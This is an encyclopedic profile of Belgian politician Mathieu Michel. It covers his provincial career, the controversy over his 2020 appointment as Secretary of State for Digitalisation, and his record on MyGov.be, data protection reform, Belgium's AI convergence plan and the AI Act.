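# Mathieu Michel: Belgian politician and Secretary of State for Digitalisation, 2020–2025

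## How did Mathieu Michel get from provincial politics to the federal government?

Mathieu Michel (born in Namur on 18 May 1979) is a Belgian politician from the Mouvement Réformateur (MR), the country's French-speaking liberal party. He was Secretary of State for Digitalisation from 1 October 2020 to 3 February 2025, in Alexander De Croo's seven-party federal coalition. A secretary of state is a junior member of the government who works under a minister, in Michel's case the prime minister. He was also responsible for administrative simplification, privacy and the Buildings Agency, which manages the federal state's property. Since 10 July 2024 he has represented Walloon Brabant in the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house of the federal parliament. He has also sat in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) since 30 September 2024, according to PACE's *Mr Mathieu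 Michel (Belgium, ALDE)*. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU.

Mathieu Michel spent his whole career before 2020 in Walloon Brabant, a province of about 400,000 people south of Brussels, where he headed the executive for eight years. His surname was much better known than he was because of his father and elder brother. His father, Louis Michel, had been deputy prime minister and a European commissioner. His brother Charles was prime minister from 2014 to 2019 and was president of the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government, when Mathieu joined the government.

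### Twenty years in Walloon Brabant

A Belgian province sits between its municipalities and the region, here Wallonia, with the federal state as a further level. Walloon Brabant has 27 municipalities and has existed only since 1995, when the old province of Brabant split along language lines. Its voters elect a provincial council, which can levy taxes and elects the executive, called the provincial college. A province of this size normally has a college of four deputies, who serve for six years and answer to the council (Behrendt, Bouhon and colleagues, 2018, *Étude sur les hypothèses d’avenir des provinces wallonnes*). The council and the college each have a president, and some press accounts of Michel confuse the two posts. He was president of the college, so he led the provincial government rather than chairing the council.

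Michel joined the party's youth wing, the Young Liberal Reformers, in 1994. His brother Charles then led its section in Jodoigne, a town in the east of the province, and entered the provincial council that same year, according to the Chancellery of the Prime Minister's *Charles Michel*. Charles entered parliament in 1999 and became a Walloon minister in 2000. Mathieu joined the provincial council in 2000, led the MR group there, and stayed in local politics for the next two decades. In 2001 he took a seat on the council of Jodoigne's public social welfare centre.

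Michel kept his provincial seat in the elections of 8 October 2006 with 5,402 preference votes (votes that name a candidate as well as a list). He also won 1,033 in the municipal election in Jodoigne, enough to claim a place in the town's executive, but became a provincial deputy instead.

By 2012 he headed his list. Wallonie's *Votes nominatifs* (2013), the official count, gives him 11,848 preference votes, more than twice as many as the next candidate. Over a third of the list's ballots that named any candidate included him. Wallonia had merged many provincial districts since 2006, so some of the rise may come from a larger electorate. The list won ten seats. On 26 October 2012 Michel became president of the college in a "purple" coalition of liberals and Socialists, and he kept the post after the 2018 elections.

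### His record as president of the college

According to two conference biographies, EDPS's *Mathieu Michel* (from the EU's data protection supervisor) and OECD's *Mathieu Michel*, Michel was in charge of property and digitalisation during these years. In their account, he developed large "New Place of Working" projects with the provincial property agency, turned all 27 municipalities into "true smart cities", and fully equipped the provincial schools with the latest computers. The biographies are flattering and use nearly the same words, so they amount to a single account, and neither includes a budget or a result.

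Brabant wallon's *Note de politique générale MR* (2023), the province's policy statement for 2024, allocates €675,000 to the property agency and €150,000 to the New Place of Working idea. The €150,000 was meant to put the concept into operation, draw up master plans and finish a housing study, so at least part of that programme was still being planned in late 2023. The same MR–Socialist majority wrote the statement three years after Michel left, to defend its own work, so it is at best indirect evidence about his presidency.

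The "smart city" claim is harder to credit to him. inBW, a company that Walloon Brabant's municipalities own jointly, runs the regional smart-territory programme for them, according to Wallonie's *Intercommunale du Brabant wallon*. It raises awareness among municipalities, supports their projects and helps them find digital tools. The province under Michel may well have pushed in the same direction, but the biographies don't define a "true" smart city or show how many of the 27 municipalities would qualify.

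Michel has also pointed to regional e-commerce as part of his digital work. The closest match in the province's later accounts is Made in BW, a platform that sells and distributes local food, cosmetics and crafts. In October 2023 it worked with 138 producers and delivered to 295 outlets, and the province expected sales of more than €1.6 million for the year. The province also planned a subsidy of €210,000 for 2024, roughly an eighth of those sales, so the platform was a working business but still needed public money. The 2024 budget also included €150,000 for digital equipment in the schools, which shows that the spending continued but gives little indication of how well equipped they were in 2020.

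The best outside evidence is a University of Liège study by Behrendt and colleagues, which compared the five Walloon provinces while Michel was in office. One category was "supracommunality", the help a province gives its municipalities jointly by funding projects that several of them share, training their staff, lending equipment or running services on their behalf. Between 2014 and 2016, Walloon Brabant's capital spending on this averaged €16.59 per inhabitant a year. The average for all five provinces was €4.68, or about €1.70 without Walloon Brabant. Walloon Brabant also spent €6.52 on sports facilities, against an average of €1.72.

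These numbers support the idea that Michel's college saw the province largely as a service to its municipalities. However, each province sorted its own spending into the researchers' categories, and the comparison doesn't measure what the spending achieved. The college also included Socialists and made its decisions as a group.

Walloon Brabant also differed from most other Walloon provinces on housing. In February 2014 a Walloon decree took housing and energy away from the provinces, and most wound down their programmes. Walloon Brabant kept its housing grants, arguing that its property market was a special case, and in 2016 signed a management contract with the local social housing agency. Behrendt and colleagues found that 3.57% of its day-to-day spending still went to housing, compared with less than 1% in Hainaut, Liège and Luxembourg. Only Namur spent a larger share.

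Michel's last budget as president was an emergency one. *€10 million reallocated for Walloon Brabant post-corona relaunch*, in The Brussels Times, reports that after the first Covid lockdown in 2020 the province cancelled calls for projects and moved €10 million into a recovery plan. Half went into a reserve until a study had identified priorities. Another €3 million was to help businesses pay off debts, and the rest went to culture, solidarity and economic partners. The Christian democrats, who were in opposition, voted for it. The greens of Ecolo abstained because they objected to scrapping the year's calls for projects, though they liked the support for small firms and culture. Michel answered that this was "only a first step" and that the province would still have its full borrowing capacity in 2021.

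The province's budget was already getting tighter. In September 2019 the Walloon government had asked the provinces to help pay for the fire and rescue services, which would cost Walloon Brabant €42 million between 2020 and 2024. The province says it cut its running costs from 2021, after Michel had left.

### A province with an uncertain future

Michel built his career at a level of government that many Walloon politicians wanted to reform or abolish, and the regions have had the legal power to abolish provincial institutions since 2014. Walloon Brabant responded by moving closer to its municipalities, mainly through the "27+1 council", where the 27 mayors meet the provincial college. In its provincial programme, MR (2024) claimed that the new Walloon government had adopted the province's model in its policy declaration.

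The Liège researchers were less sure that such a body could replace a province, which can tax because voters elect its council. Behrendt and colleagues wrote that a council of this kind gets the two local levels talking and gives joint projects some structure, but has no power to tax and is not bound by the transparency rules that apply to a province.

Michel has since used much the same argument against the current Walloon reform, which would end provincial elections from 2030 and hand joint tasks to five new bodies under assemblies of mayors. Michel (2025), in *Réforme des provinces wallonnes et avenir de la supracommunalité*, accepts that mayors coordinate well but calls their assembly a poor substitute for an elected one, because voters could not back or reject its programme. He wants each territory to have a directly elected council with its own budget, alongside a conference of mayors.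 He considers the promised saving of €3 million small compared with the cost of the dozens of agencies and intermunicipal companies that would survive. He also expects taxes to rise in Walloon Brabant if a uniform tax replaces the provincial surcharge on property tax, which is low there. Michel owes his career to the institution he is defending, but the point about taxation and elections does not depend on his word, because the Liège team had reached it seven years earlier.

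### The appointment of October 2020

When the De Croo government took office on 1 October 2020, MR president Georges-Louis Bouchez gave one of the party's posts to Michel, a choice few had expected. Gabriela Galindo wrote in The Brussels Times that November that it had "raised eyebrows" because of his family ties and his lack of experience outside regional politics.

The sharpest critic was Pascal Delwit, a political scientist at the Université libre de Bruxelles. In a profile by Maarten Rabaey published on 28 November 2020 in Zeno, the weekend magazine of the Flemish newspaper De Morgen, Delwit called the appointment "monarchical" and a "democratic problem". He thought Michel would never have become secretary of state if he had not been Louis's son and Charles's brother. Delwit said one could not blame talented people such as Charles Michel or De Croo for following their fathers, but he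 objected to the size of Mathieu's jump. Hardly anyone knew Mathieu Michel, even in Wallonia, and according to Delwit nobody had ever entered a federal government from so modest a post.

Delwit mistakenly described Michel as chair of the provincial council, when he ran the provincial executive, which is a bigger job. But the executive was small. Behrendt and colleagues counted the equivalent of 917 full-time staff in 2016, excluding subsidised teachers, compared with 4,216 in Hainaut. Delwit's error therefore weakens his point but doesn't refute it.

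Delwit also said he could not imagine that Mathieu had been party president Bouchez's own first choice. Bouchez and Charles Michel had spoken by telephone on the evening of the appointment, and the call soon became notorious in French-speaking Belgium. Delwit added that a small circle had made the decision without telling even Willy Borsus, a former head of the Walloon government and one of the party's leading figures. This is informed inference, as Delwit offered no direct evidence of what Bouchez and Charles Michel said on the call.

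Delwit's last objection was that Michel, who had studied communication, had built up few skills for a digital portfolio. He was more cautious on this point and said it was too early to judge Michel's qualities or lack of them.

"I don't come from nowhere," Michel told the business newspaper L'Echo that same week, in remarks that Zeno reprinted. He said that three experiences had justified Bouchez's call. The first was managing property and creating the provincial property agency, which fitted his responsibility for the Buildings Agency. He also said he had already worked in Walloon Brabant on digital matters that he now dealt with at federal level, namely smart cities, regional e-commerce and digital skills. The property experience is the stronger argument, because the two jobs are similar, though they differ in scale. He weakened the digital argument in the same interview when, asked to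 name Belgium's digital ambassadors, he could think only of Odoo, a software company from his own province.

Tanguy Stuckens, an MR colleague from the provincial college, defended Michel after critics mocked him for using no social network except Facebook. Stuckens replied that this was a matter of communication, whereas digital policy was mostly about economic development. He said Michel had done a lot in that area and that Walloon Brabant was now ahead of the other Walloon provinces. Stuckens also thought the Michel surname was both a help and a burden, because it made a newcomer known quickly but led people to expect immediate results. He said no other new secretary of state had faced such scrutiny in the first weeks. Stuckens was hardly neutral, as he had worked for Louis Michel and later held the college presidency himself.

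The two sides were partly answering different questions, and both could be right. Delwit was explaining why the party picked this provincial politician over others, while Michel and Stuckens were arguing that he could do the work. Michel had real executive experience and a personal vote, but the head of a small province with a different surname would probably not have got that telephone call. Michel expected the issue to fade. He told L'Echo that people in Walloon Brabant called him Mathieu, and that in a few years people in the federal government quarter would too.

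### The dispute over his Dutch

In November 2020 Michel presented his policy plans to the Chamber, partly in Dutch, the language of most Belgians. He stammered, searched for words and switched to French. A clip spread online, along with a comparison to Mr Bean that some journalists repeated. Viewers also seized on his apparent claim that social media were no place to discuss politics.

Michel told the newspaper La Libre Belgique that the clip lacked context. He said he had been describing a digital platform where citizens could take part in the debate on the next reform of the Belgian state, and had meant that ordinary social networks did not suit such a formal procedure. Bouchez defended him with the same argument. The explanation is plausible, but it does not address the complaint about his Dutch.

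Didier Reynders, a former president of Michel's party, the MR, and then European commissioner for justice, made the same complaint. He told the news agency Belga that it was "a pity and even catastrophic" for secretaries of state not to speak the other community's language, and thought it a particular problem for a government without a majority in Flanders. Stuckens said Michel just needed to brush up his Dutch. Michel had not needed the language as a provincial deputy since 2006, he said, but what he had learned at school and at home in Jodoigne, near the language border, would come back within months.

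## What were his four portfolios, and what did he do with them?

Michel was responsible for digitalisation, administrative simplification, privacy and the Buildings Agency. The first three overlapped, because most of his simplification projects were digital and many involved moving personal data between authorities.

The Buildings Agency was unlike his other three portfolios. It provides and maintains premises for federal services, including courts and prisons, but the ministers who use the buildings decide what happens in them. The justice minister, for instance, sets prison policy. When Michel left office in February 2025, Vanessa Matz took over the Buildings Agency and digitalisation, and Vincent Van Peteghem took over simplification.

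Michel had less control over digital policy than his title suggests. Petra De Sutter, a minister from the Flemish greens, handled telecoms, including 5G and fibre. The Communities, the language-based governments that run Belgium's schools, are responsible for education and training. That left Michel mainly with the federal government's own online services and with getting the different levels of government to work together.

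### MyGov.be

His main digital measure was MyGov.be, a phone app for official documents and proof of identity. BOSA, the federal department that runs digital administration, developed the app (G-Cloud, 2025). In September 2023 the government expected a first version by the end of the year (news.belgium.be, 2023). The app launched on 14 May 2024, less than four weeks before the federal elections.

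Using the MyGov.be app is voluntary. Users activate it with an electronic identity card or with Itsme, a private login app owned by a group of Belgian banks and telecom operators. At launch, users could view their identity data, open their eBox (a secure mailbox for official post) and retrieve documents such as birth and marriage certificates, Covid vaccination certificates and the isi+ health insurance card, according to news.belgium.be's *Lancement de MyGov.be ce 14 mai 2024* (2024). Michel says the app creates no new database, because the data stay with the administrations that already hold them.

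The app's designers also wanted people to be able to share one fact about themselves without showing a whole document. For example, the app would confirm that someone is an adult without revealing their name and exact date of birth, as an identity card does. The first version lacked this feature, which the government left for a later one.

Later in 2024, the app began to show social statuses, which give people access to reduced tariffs and other benefits. The app stores the list on the user's phone and gives each status its own QR code, valid for 15 days. The holder shows the code for the relevant status and shares only the information needed to check the entitlement (news.belgium.be, 2024). Michel planned to use the same principle for online age checks. He told a Chamber committee that December that sharing only the "adult" attribute would guarantee "total anonymity" (Chambre des représentants,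 2024). That claim was too strong, because hiding a user's name from a website does not guarantee that no one else, such as the app's operator, could see that the check had taken place.

Computable, a Belgian IT magazine, wrote that the app offered little more than the eBox at launch, because its identity card and driving licence would have no legal force until 2025 or 2026. It pointed out that Flanders had released a citizen app in 2022, which by then held far more information. The federal government also warned users that not every document in its own app was legally valid yet.

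Computable also reported that Michel had received €50 million for the app four years earlier, but the app may well have cost less. In a committee debate in November 2023, the Christian democrat Koen Geens said the national recovery plan included an extra €54 million before VAT for digital government. That money also had to pay for an EU-wide portal to public services and a programme to open up government data. If the two figures refer to the same money, the app was only one of several projects it funded.

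In October 2025, after Michel had left the government, the app gained a login function, so people could use it instead of Itsme or a card reader to reach their tax return or pension file. By then more than 400,000 Belgians had activated it, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium launches MyGov.be, a state-run alternative to Itsme*. Matz later put installations at 503,751, or about one for every 23 inhabitants, according to The Brussels Times' *Modernisation minister wants digital identity cards by next year*. A fully valid digital identity card was not yet available.

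Michel defends the app mainly as a matter of sovereignty. He told The Brussels Times that it was "foolishness" for the state to depend on a private company for something as essential as identifying its citizens. He wanted a public alternative in case a foreign buyer took over Itsme, and said that talks to get stronger guarantees from the company had never succeeded. Vincent Defrenne, co-founder of the security firm NVISO, replied that a single system can be safer and easier to use. Michel said he had never heard that argument, and that several options made the system more resilient. But Ismaël Nuino, an MP from the centrist party Les Engagés, had made a similar point to him in December 2024, warning against setting up competing tools when Itsme already worked well. The case for a fallback is still good, because people can activate MyGov.be with an identity card and so do not need Itsme.

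### ConnectO

In February 2022 Michel presented ConnectO, a plan to train more than 10,000 "relay persons" to help others use digital services. His partners included BOSA and the charity Bibliothèques Sans Frontières (Libraries Without Borders). *Invitation conférence de presse de Mathieu Michel* (news.belgium.be, 2022), the invitation to the launch, cited a King Baudouin Foundation estimate that the digital divide affected 40% of the population.

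The target was large, but it was for the number of helpers, not the number of people they would help. When Michel reviewed his record before the committee in December 2024, he praised the "remarkable work" on digital inclusion and said Belgian standards were improving. He did not say how many people ConnectO had trained or whether they had made a difference.

### Administrative simplification

Michel's simplification work centred on the "only once" principle, which holds that an authority should not ask people for information the state already has. Departments need the legal right and the technical means to exchange data for this to work, so Michel planned to revise the "only once" law, the 2012 law on the federal service that passes data between departments, and the 2016 law on the reuse of public information. He also promised a law on regulatory sandboxes, which let organisations test new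 technology in ways the normal rules would forbid.

All four texts were still with the government on 14 November 2023, when the Chamber's justice committee discussed his last policy note. *Note de politique générale* (D'Haese, 2023) is the official account of that debate. The open data bill was awaiting its second reading by ministers, and the bill on data exchange was due before them two weeks later. Talks on sandboxes would start in December. The consultancy Deloitte was still examining the "only once" law. The Chamber's last full sitting before the elections was planned for 8 May 2024.

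Christoph D'Haese, a member of the Flemish nationalist N-VA, told Michel that he should also have been put in charge of procrastination. He said the committee had seen only one digital law adopted since 2020, the eBox law of 13 July 2023, which had eleven articles and came from an N-VA proposal. D'Haese was in the opposition and was the harshest critic in the debate, and he also wrote its official record. But Geens, whose party was in the coalition, noted too that Michel was announcing the same bills again, and asked what he could still submit in the coming months. Katja Gabriëls, a Flemish liberal from another coalition party, found the repetition logical at the end of a term but wanted a stricter timetable for changing the privacy act.

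Michel answered that details could delay a file and that he had spent much of his time on European legislation because Belgium was too small to take on Facebook or Google alone. This reasonably explains his priorities on technology companies, but it explains much less about the "only once" law, which concerned how Belgium's own departments share data.

Geens also asked why the staff budget for digitalisation, simplification and privacy had risen from €420,000 to €13.95 million. Michel said the money had been transferred from existing budgets for e-government jobs. The increase therefore does not show that he had built up a much larger team.

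His Dutch came up again three years after his first appearance, when D'Haese complained that Michel had hardly used the language that day. Michel said he thought he had spoken enough of it, then gave his closing reply in Dutch.

### Privacy and its limits

Michel could propose privacy laws but not enforce them. This limit came up in parliament after a cyberattack on Limburg.net, a waste company jointly owned by municipalities in the province of Limburg. In December 2023 hackers stole personal data from the company and demanded $100,000, then released the data after it refused to pay. The Green MP Barbara Creemers asked Michel who checked such bodies, and why a waste company had files on people who had turned down an inheritance. He replied that inspections were a job for the Data Protection Authority, which was already investigating, while the government could raise awareness and tighten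 security rules. The exchange is in the Chambre des représentants' *Compte rendu intégral avec compte rendu analytique traduit* (2024).

One of his privacy projects was my.data.belgium.be, a website where people can see which public services have consulted their data in the past six months. D'Haese asked whether the state kept these records for longer, since someone might need them in court. Michel said six months was not a fixed technical limit and the government could extend it. He had no figures on use beyond a peak in the first days. The Flemish socialist Kris Verduyckt suspected that many people did not know how to use the site.

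Michel also had Belgium's privacy act evaluated. The act supplements the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. He wanted the evaluation to clarify legal terms, identify rules that hindered data exchange and examine how the supervisory bodies worked. He promised an amending bill for 2023, then postponed it to 2024. The reform of the Data Protection Authority came first because Belgium was already in trouble with the European Commission over the authority.

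### The fight over the Data Protection Authority

The Commission complained about the authority's external members, who helped decide its opinions and penalties without being full-time staff. Some of them also held senior government posts. The best known was Frank Robben, who ran the social security data exchange, the eHealth platform and Smals, the state's main IT contractor. ActuIA reported in December 2021 that two other members with government jobs had already resigned, and that Belgium had until 12 January 2022 to solve the problem or risk being taken to the EU Court of Justice. Robben said he had only wanted to contribute to the authority's work and that people had wrongly attributed other intentions to him.

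The authority was also divided internally. One of its five directors, Alexandra Jaspar, resigned. According to The Brussels Times' *Belgium's Data Protection Authority director Alexandra Jaspar resigns*, she said its chairman, David Stevens, was thwarting her department and that his close contacts with ministers made the authority more lenient with government agencies.

Michel told MPs that the data protection authority had to be the priority and that the law needed to be readable, with more accountability and transparency. Ministers approved his draft on 28 January 2022. Under the draft, the management committee would make decisions collectively, and the authority would be the only body competent to supervise the GDPR. The external members would become experts who could advise but no longer take part in deliberations. The government's *Renforcement de l'indépendance et de la gouvernance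 de l'Autorité de protection* (news.belgium.be, 2022) presented the changes as a way to strengthen the authority's independence.

In its *Avis concernant un avant-projet de loi modifiant la loi du 3 décembre* (2022), the Autorité de protection des données supported collective management and a clearer division of tasks, but warned that the draft as a whole seriously endangered its independence. Its first objection was that the draft cut short the external members' terms. Michel meant the draft to remedy one breach of EU law, but this provision risked causing another. The EU Court of Justice had ruled against Hungary for ending a privacy regulator's term early, and had held that a reorganisation did not justify this.

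The authority also objected to the powers the draft gave the Chamber. MPs would approve the authority's strategic plan, internal rules and pool of experts, and would evaluate members who wanted a second term. The authority feared that its members would start to anticipate the wishes of the political majority. The draft also required it to take due account of other fundamental rights, which it saw as an instruction to treat privacy violations more leniently. That reading is debatable, since the authority agreed that it had to weigh those rights.

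On 6 April 2022 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, wrote to Michel, De Croo and the president of the Chamber. EDPB (2022) raised the same concern about the shortened terms and questioned the wider parliamentary control. It also criticised new grounds for dismissal, such as failing to respect the collective nature of the management committee, because the GDPR allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or when a member no longer meets the conditions for the job. The Belgian authority belongs to the board and had sent it an opinion, so the board's judgement was not wholly independent. But the board had no jobs or budget of its own at stake in Belgium, and it read the Hungarian case the same way.

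Much of the disagreement was about whether Belgium still needed such a large reform. The authority argued that the immediate threat from the Commission had passed and that a few targeted changes would have been enough. The board also noted that the dispute over the external members had been resolved. But Michel saw the draft as the first part of a broader overhaul of privacy law, which he expected to take at least two years.

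On 20 July 2022 the Chamber dismissed two of the authority's members, who had no right to appeal to a court. The Commission opened a new case against Belgium for this reason the following January, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported. The decision was the Chamber's, not Michel's, but it made the authority's worries about parliamentary power more credible.

In the full Chamber, the opposition objected that Michel's bill to reform the Data Protection Authority changed how the Chamber appointed directors while an appointment procedure was already under way. It had the bill sent to the Council of State, which advises on draft laws. Michel said a transitional clause would avoid the problem, according to The Brussels Times' *Draft law reforming the Data Protection Authority referred to the Council*.

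The Chamber had passed the reform by March 2024. Michel then confirmed that the sitting directors would keep their posts until their terms came up for renewal in 2025, and said the government had included this clause to respect the European case law. The clause protected the directors, whereas the original complaint had been about the external members. Michel also acknowledged that the authority would probably need more than the €13 million it had received. In 2022 the authority had complained that its requests for more staff and money had largely failed.

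Michel also opposed a separate Flemish regulator, the Vlaamse Toezichtcommissie. He argued that different bodies would interpret the same rules differently, and that the EU institutions recognised only the federal authority. The second argument is weaker because the GDPR allows a country to have several regulators, as Germany does. D'Haese wanted a cooperation agreement between the two bodies and pointed to a Constitutional Court ruling on their powers. Michel said the question went beyond the legal debate, but he did not address the ruling.

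### The exchange with Ismaël Nuino

On 11 December 2024, when Michel was a caretaker with less than two months left in office, Nuino questioned him about the Commission's latest Digital Decade report, which tracks each country's progress towards the EU's 2030 digital targets. Nuino said that 5G covered only 40% of Belgian households, compared with an EU average of 89.3%, and that fibre reached 25% of homes, compared with 64%. Computing students made up 3% of all students, compared with 4.5% in the EU. Nuino was not trying to embarrass Michel, as his party, Les Engagés, was negotiating to enter a government with Michel's, and he accepted that much of this was outside Michel's control.

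Michel replied by citing the parts of the report about his own work, which described Belgium as a forerunner in digital public services, notably because of the wallet app. He said that 69% of Belgians used the internet to deal with the authorities and that he was "very satisfied" to have met all the goals he had set himself. He referred the question about networks to De Sutter and the one about students to the Communities, though he added that high labour costs made it harder for Belgium to attract digital talent.

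Nuino then brought up the Digital Economy and Society Index, the EU's former ranking of its members. Belgium had fallen from sixth place in 2017 to sixteenth in 2022, although the previous government had wanted to reach the top three. Michel pointed out that the index had ended in 2023. He said he regretted this because several projects took time to show results and would have helped Belgium climb.

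Nobody can now test that prediction. The fall does not clearly show how well Michel performed, because he took office more than halfway through the period and the index also covered networks and skills. But the end of the ranking did not refute Nuino's point that Belgium had lost ground, and the Digital Decade report that Michel preferred showed some of the same weaknesses.

Michel's record on coordination was weaker. In April 2023 the government agreed, at his proposal, to add digital policy to an existing interministerial conference, where federal and regional ministers meet. According to news.belgium.be's *Extension de la Conférence interministérielle Mobilité, Infrastructure et Télécommunications* (2023), the conference would prepare common priorities on matters such as digital skills and compatible IT systems, and meet at least twice a year. That November Michel told MPs that it should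 still meet before the elections.

The conference had still not met when Nuino asked about it. Michel blamed the complications of the elections and said that finding a date was a priority. He added that officials from different governments were already working together on MyGov.be and the EU portal. The elections explain only part of the delay, because the conference had had more than a year to meet before them. Unlike networks and schools, which were other people's responsibility, the conference was Michel's own response to Belgium's divided digital policy.

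## What did he do and say on artificial intelligence and in the EU presidency?

Belgium's policy on artificial intelligence (AI), like the rest of its digital policy, was divided. Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels each had their own AI strategy, and in 2022 the federal government adopted a plan to align them, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium unveils strategy to become 'major and reliable AI nation'*. Michel's main AI projects at home were that plan and an ethics committee. In the first half of 2024, he also spoke for Belgium while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states adopt EU law. During the presidency, the Council adopted the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI.

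### The national convergence plan

The government approved the plan on 28 October 2022. Its nine objectives are trustworthy AI, cybersecurity, competitiveness, a data-based economy, health, mobility, the environment, training and public services. They cover about 70 lines of action, and Michel said they should make Belgium a European leader in AI, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium wants to become European leader in AI*. His argument was largely economic. He said Belgium should not miss out on an AI market that he put at $60 billion in 2021 and expected to reach $400 billion in 2028.

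The Belgian federal government's *Plan National de convergence pour le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* is more modest about where the country stood, calling Belgium a "challenger" in world rankings and estimating that 20 to 25% of its companies used AI. It describes this share as average for Europe, although it also cites a European Commission study that put the European figure at just over 40%. Companies that wanted to use AI struggled most with a shortage of skills and the need to reorganise their work, and less with legal uncertainty. The plan's remedies include training, advice for small firms, regulatory sandboxes and a fund of about €75 million for research-based start-ups. Many of the other action points, such as "demystifying" AI for entrepreneurs, are too vague to check.

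Michel shared responsibility for the plan with two ministers. The official announcement, SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Plan national de convergence pour le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2022), lists him alongside Pierre-Yves Dermagne (economy) and Petra De Sutter (telecoms). The three had to appoint the plan's steering committee jointly. The committee had 12 members from ministers' offices, federal departments, universities, the National Labour Council and other public bodies. The regions could send only observers.

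This arrangement was awkward because the regions had much of the money. Flanders alone invested €153.5 million in AI in 2024, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The federal AI Fund, which pays for applied research in fields such as health and cybersecurity, had €3 million a year. The fund was only part of the federal effort, but the gap suggests that the federal government was better placed to coordinate than to lead.

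The steering committee that coordinates the plan was set up only in May 2024, 19 months after ministers approved the plan and a month before the federal elections. Belgium also created an observatory that maps AI applications, start-ups, research and training, but it was still preparing a federal data strategy when the OECD reviewed its progress. Michel pointed to an open-source tool that lets organisations assess the ethics of their own AI systems. He also told MPs that the use of AI by small and medium-sized firms had risen to 12.5% between 2021 and 2023. This is weak evidence that the plan worked, because the growth began before the plan existed and came before the steering committee was set up.

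### The Stanford ranking

Michel's favourite evidence for the plan was a Stanford University ranking. On 11 December 2024 he told a Chamber committee that Stanford had just ranked Belgium third for its authorities' commitment to AI, behind the United States and the United Kingdom. He said the plan had lifted the country from seventh in 2022.

Belgium did come third, but in a sub-index on policy, governance and public engagement rather than in the overall ranking. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compared 36 countries on 42 indicators. Belgium scored 55.92 points in the sub-index, behind the United States with 63.14 and the United Kingdom with 60.21. It was not in the overall top ten for 2023, which the United States, China and the United Kingdom led.

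That sub-index has six indicators. Three are political: whether a country has an AI strategy, how many laws on AI it has passed, and how often its parliament mentions the subject. The other three measure how much people discuss AI on social media and how positive they are about it. None of them measures how well public authorities use AI or whether a government has carried out its strategy.

Belgium's high score is probably due largely to its laws. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) found that Belgium passed five laws mentioning AI in 2023, more than any other country it examined. France, South Korea and the United Kingdom passed three each. The count includes laws that mention AI only in passing, and it covers laws from the whole government, not just from Michel.

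Even if Belgium did rise from seventh to third, as Michel said, his convergence plan may have contributed little. The strategy indicator only records whether a country has a strategy, and Belgium had presented its first one in 2019, before Michel took office. Fattorini and colleagues also warn that an unusually high or low value can shift a country's position in the ranking in a single year.

### The ethics committee

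The plan also included setting up a committee to advise on the ethical use of AI in federal public services. Ministers approved a draft decree to create it on 7 July 2023. According to SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Création d'un comité consultatif d'éthique des données et de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), the aims were to make officials more responsible and more aware of ethical questions, and to show citizens that the federal administration set a good example. Michel shared responsibility for the proposal with De Sutter and the budget secretary, Alexia Bertrand.

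That November, Michel told the Chamber's justice committee that the advisory committee would have five members with expertise in AI and in fields such as law, privacy and sustainability (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, 2023). Federal departments and ministers could ask for its advice, and it could also act on its own initiative, but its recommendations would not be binding. It would not supervise compliance with the AI Act.

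The Flemish socialist Kris Verduyckt had called for such a committee and welcomed it. He cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which he said a badly flawed use of AI had brought down a government. But he regretted that parliament could not consult the experts, and asked why their advice would go only to the government and remain private. Michel replied that the committee existed to support the executive and that BOSA, the federal digital department, would pay for it. He thus gave a reason for excluding parliament, but none for keeping the advice private. Because the advice was neither public nor binding, the committee could do little if a minister ignored it.

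Belgium set up the committee in May 2024, according to the OECD. That may be when it was legally created rather than when it started work, because Michel had said the call for candidates would follow only after the decree was published.

### His part in the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council and the European Parliament then had to agree on a text, and the country holding the Council presidency negotiated for the member states. Spain held the presidency when the two sides reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

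Michel had predicted this sequence accurately. On 14 November 2023 he told MPs that Spain wanted to settle every political question at the last round of talks in December. After that, only the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) would need work. The finishing touches and the vote would come under Belgium's presidency.

The remaining steps took more than five months. The European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024, and the member states' ambassadors cleared it on 15 May. Ministers adopted it without debate, as an "A" item, on 21 May. JURIST's *EU officially approves world's first landmark AI legislation* reports that the vote was unanimous. This fits the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2024), which record Hungarian votes against three energy laws that day but none against the AI Act.

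The minutes do not record whether Michel or De Sutter chaired that item. Both spoke for the presidency in the official summary, the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 21 May 2024* (2024). De Sutter, who outranked him as a deputy prime minister, announced the Act's adoption and called the day historic, while Michel commented on Europe's wider digital transformation. He also did not have sole charge of Belgium's own position during the earlier negotiations, because the convergence plan had made the federal economics department, under Dermagne, responsible for coordinating it.

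In December 2024 Michel told MPs that the negotiation of the AI Act had "ended under the Belgian presidency". That is correct procedurally but misleading, because the bargaining had finished under Spain. Belgium still had to turn the political deal into a final text and keep the member states behind it, and Michel was one of the politicians who represented Belgium during this work. The evidence does not show that he was an architect of the law or its chief negotiator.

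He also gave MPs the wrong date for the AI Act. Answering Ismaël Nuino, who thought Belgium still had to transpose the Act into national law, Michel said it would become mandatory in February 2026. He did not correct Nuino, although the Act is an EU regulation and applies directly. It had entered into force on 1 August 2024. The first obligations, including bans on certain practices, were due from February 2025, less than two months after Michel spoke. Rules for general-purpose models were to follow in August 2025 and most other provisions in August 2026.

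In June 2026 the Council approved a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, according to the Council of the EU. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

### The EU's next digital policy

At the same meeting in May 2024, ministers approved conclusions on the future of EU digital policy. These set out what member states wanted from the next Commission and Parliament on subjects such as infrastructure, data, skills and digital government. Such conclusions give political direction but are not law.

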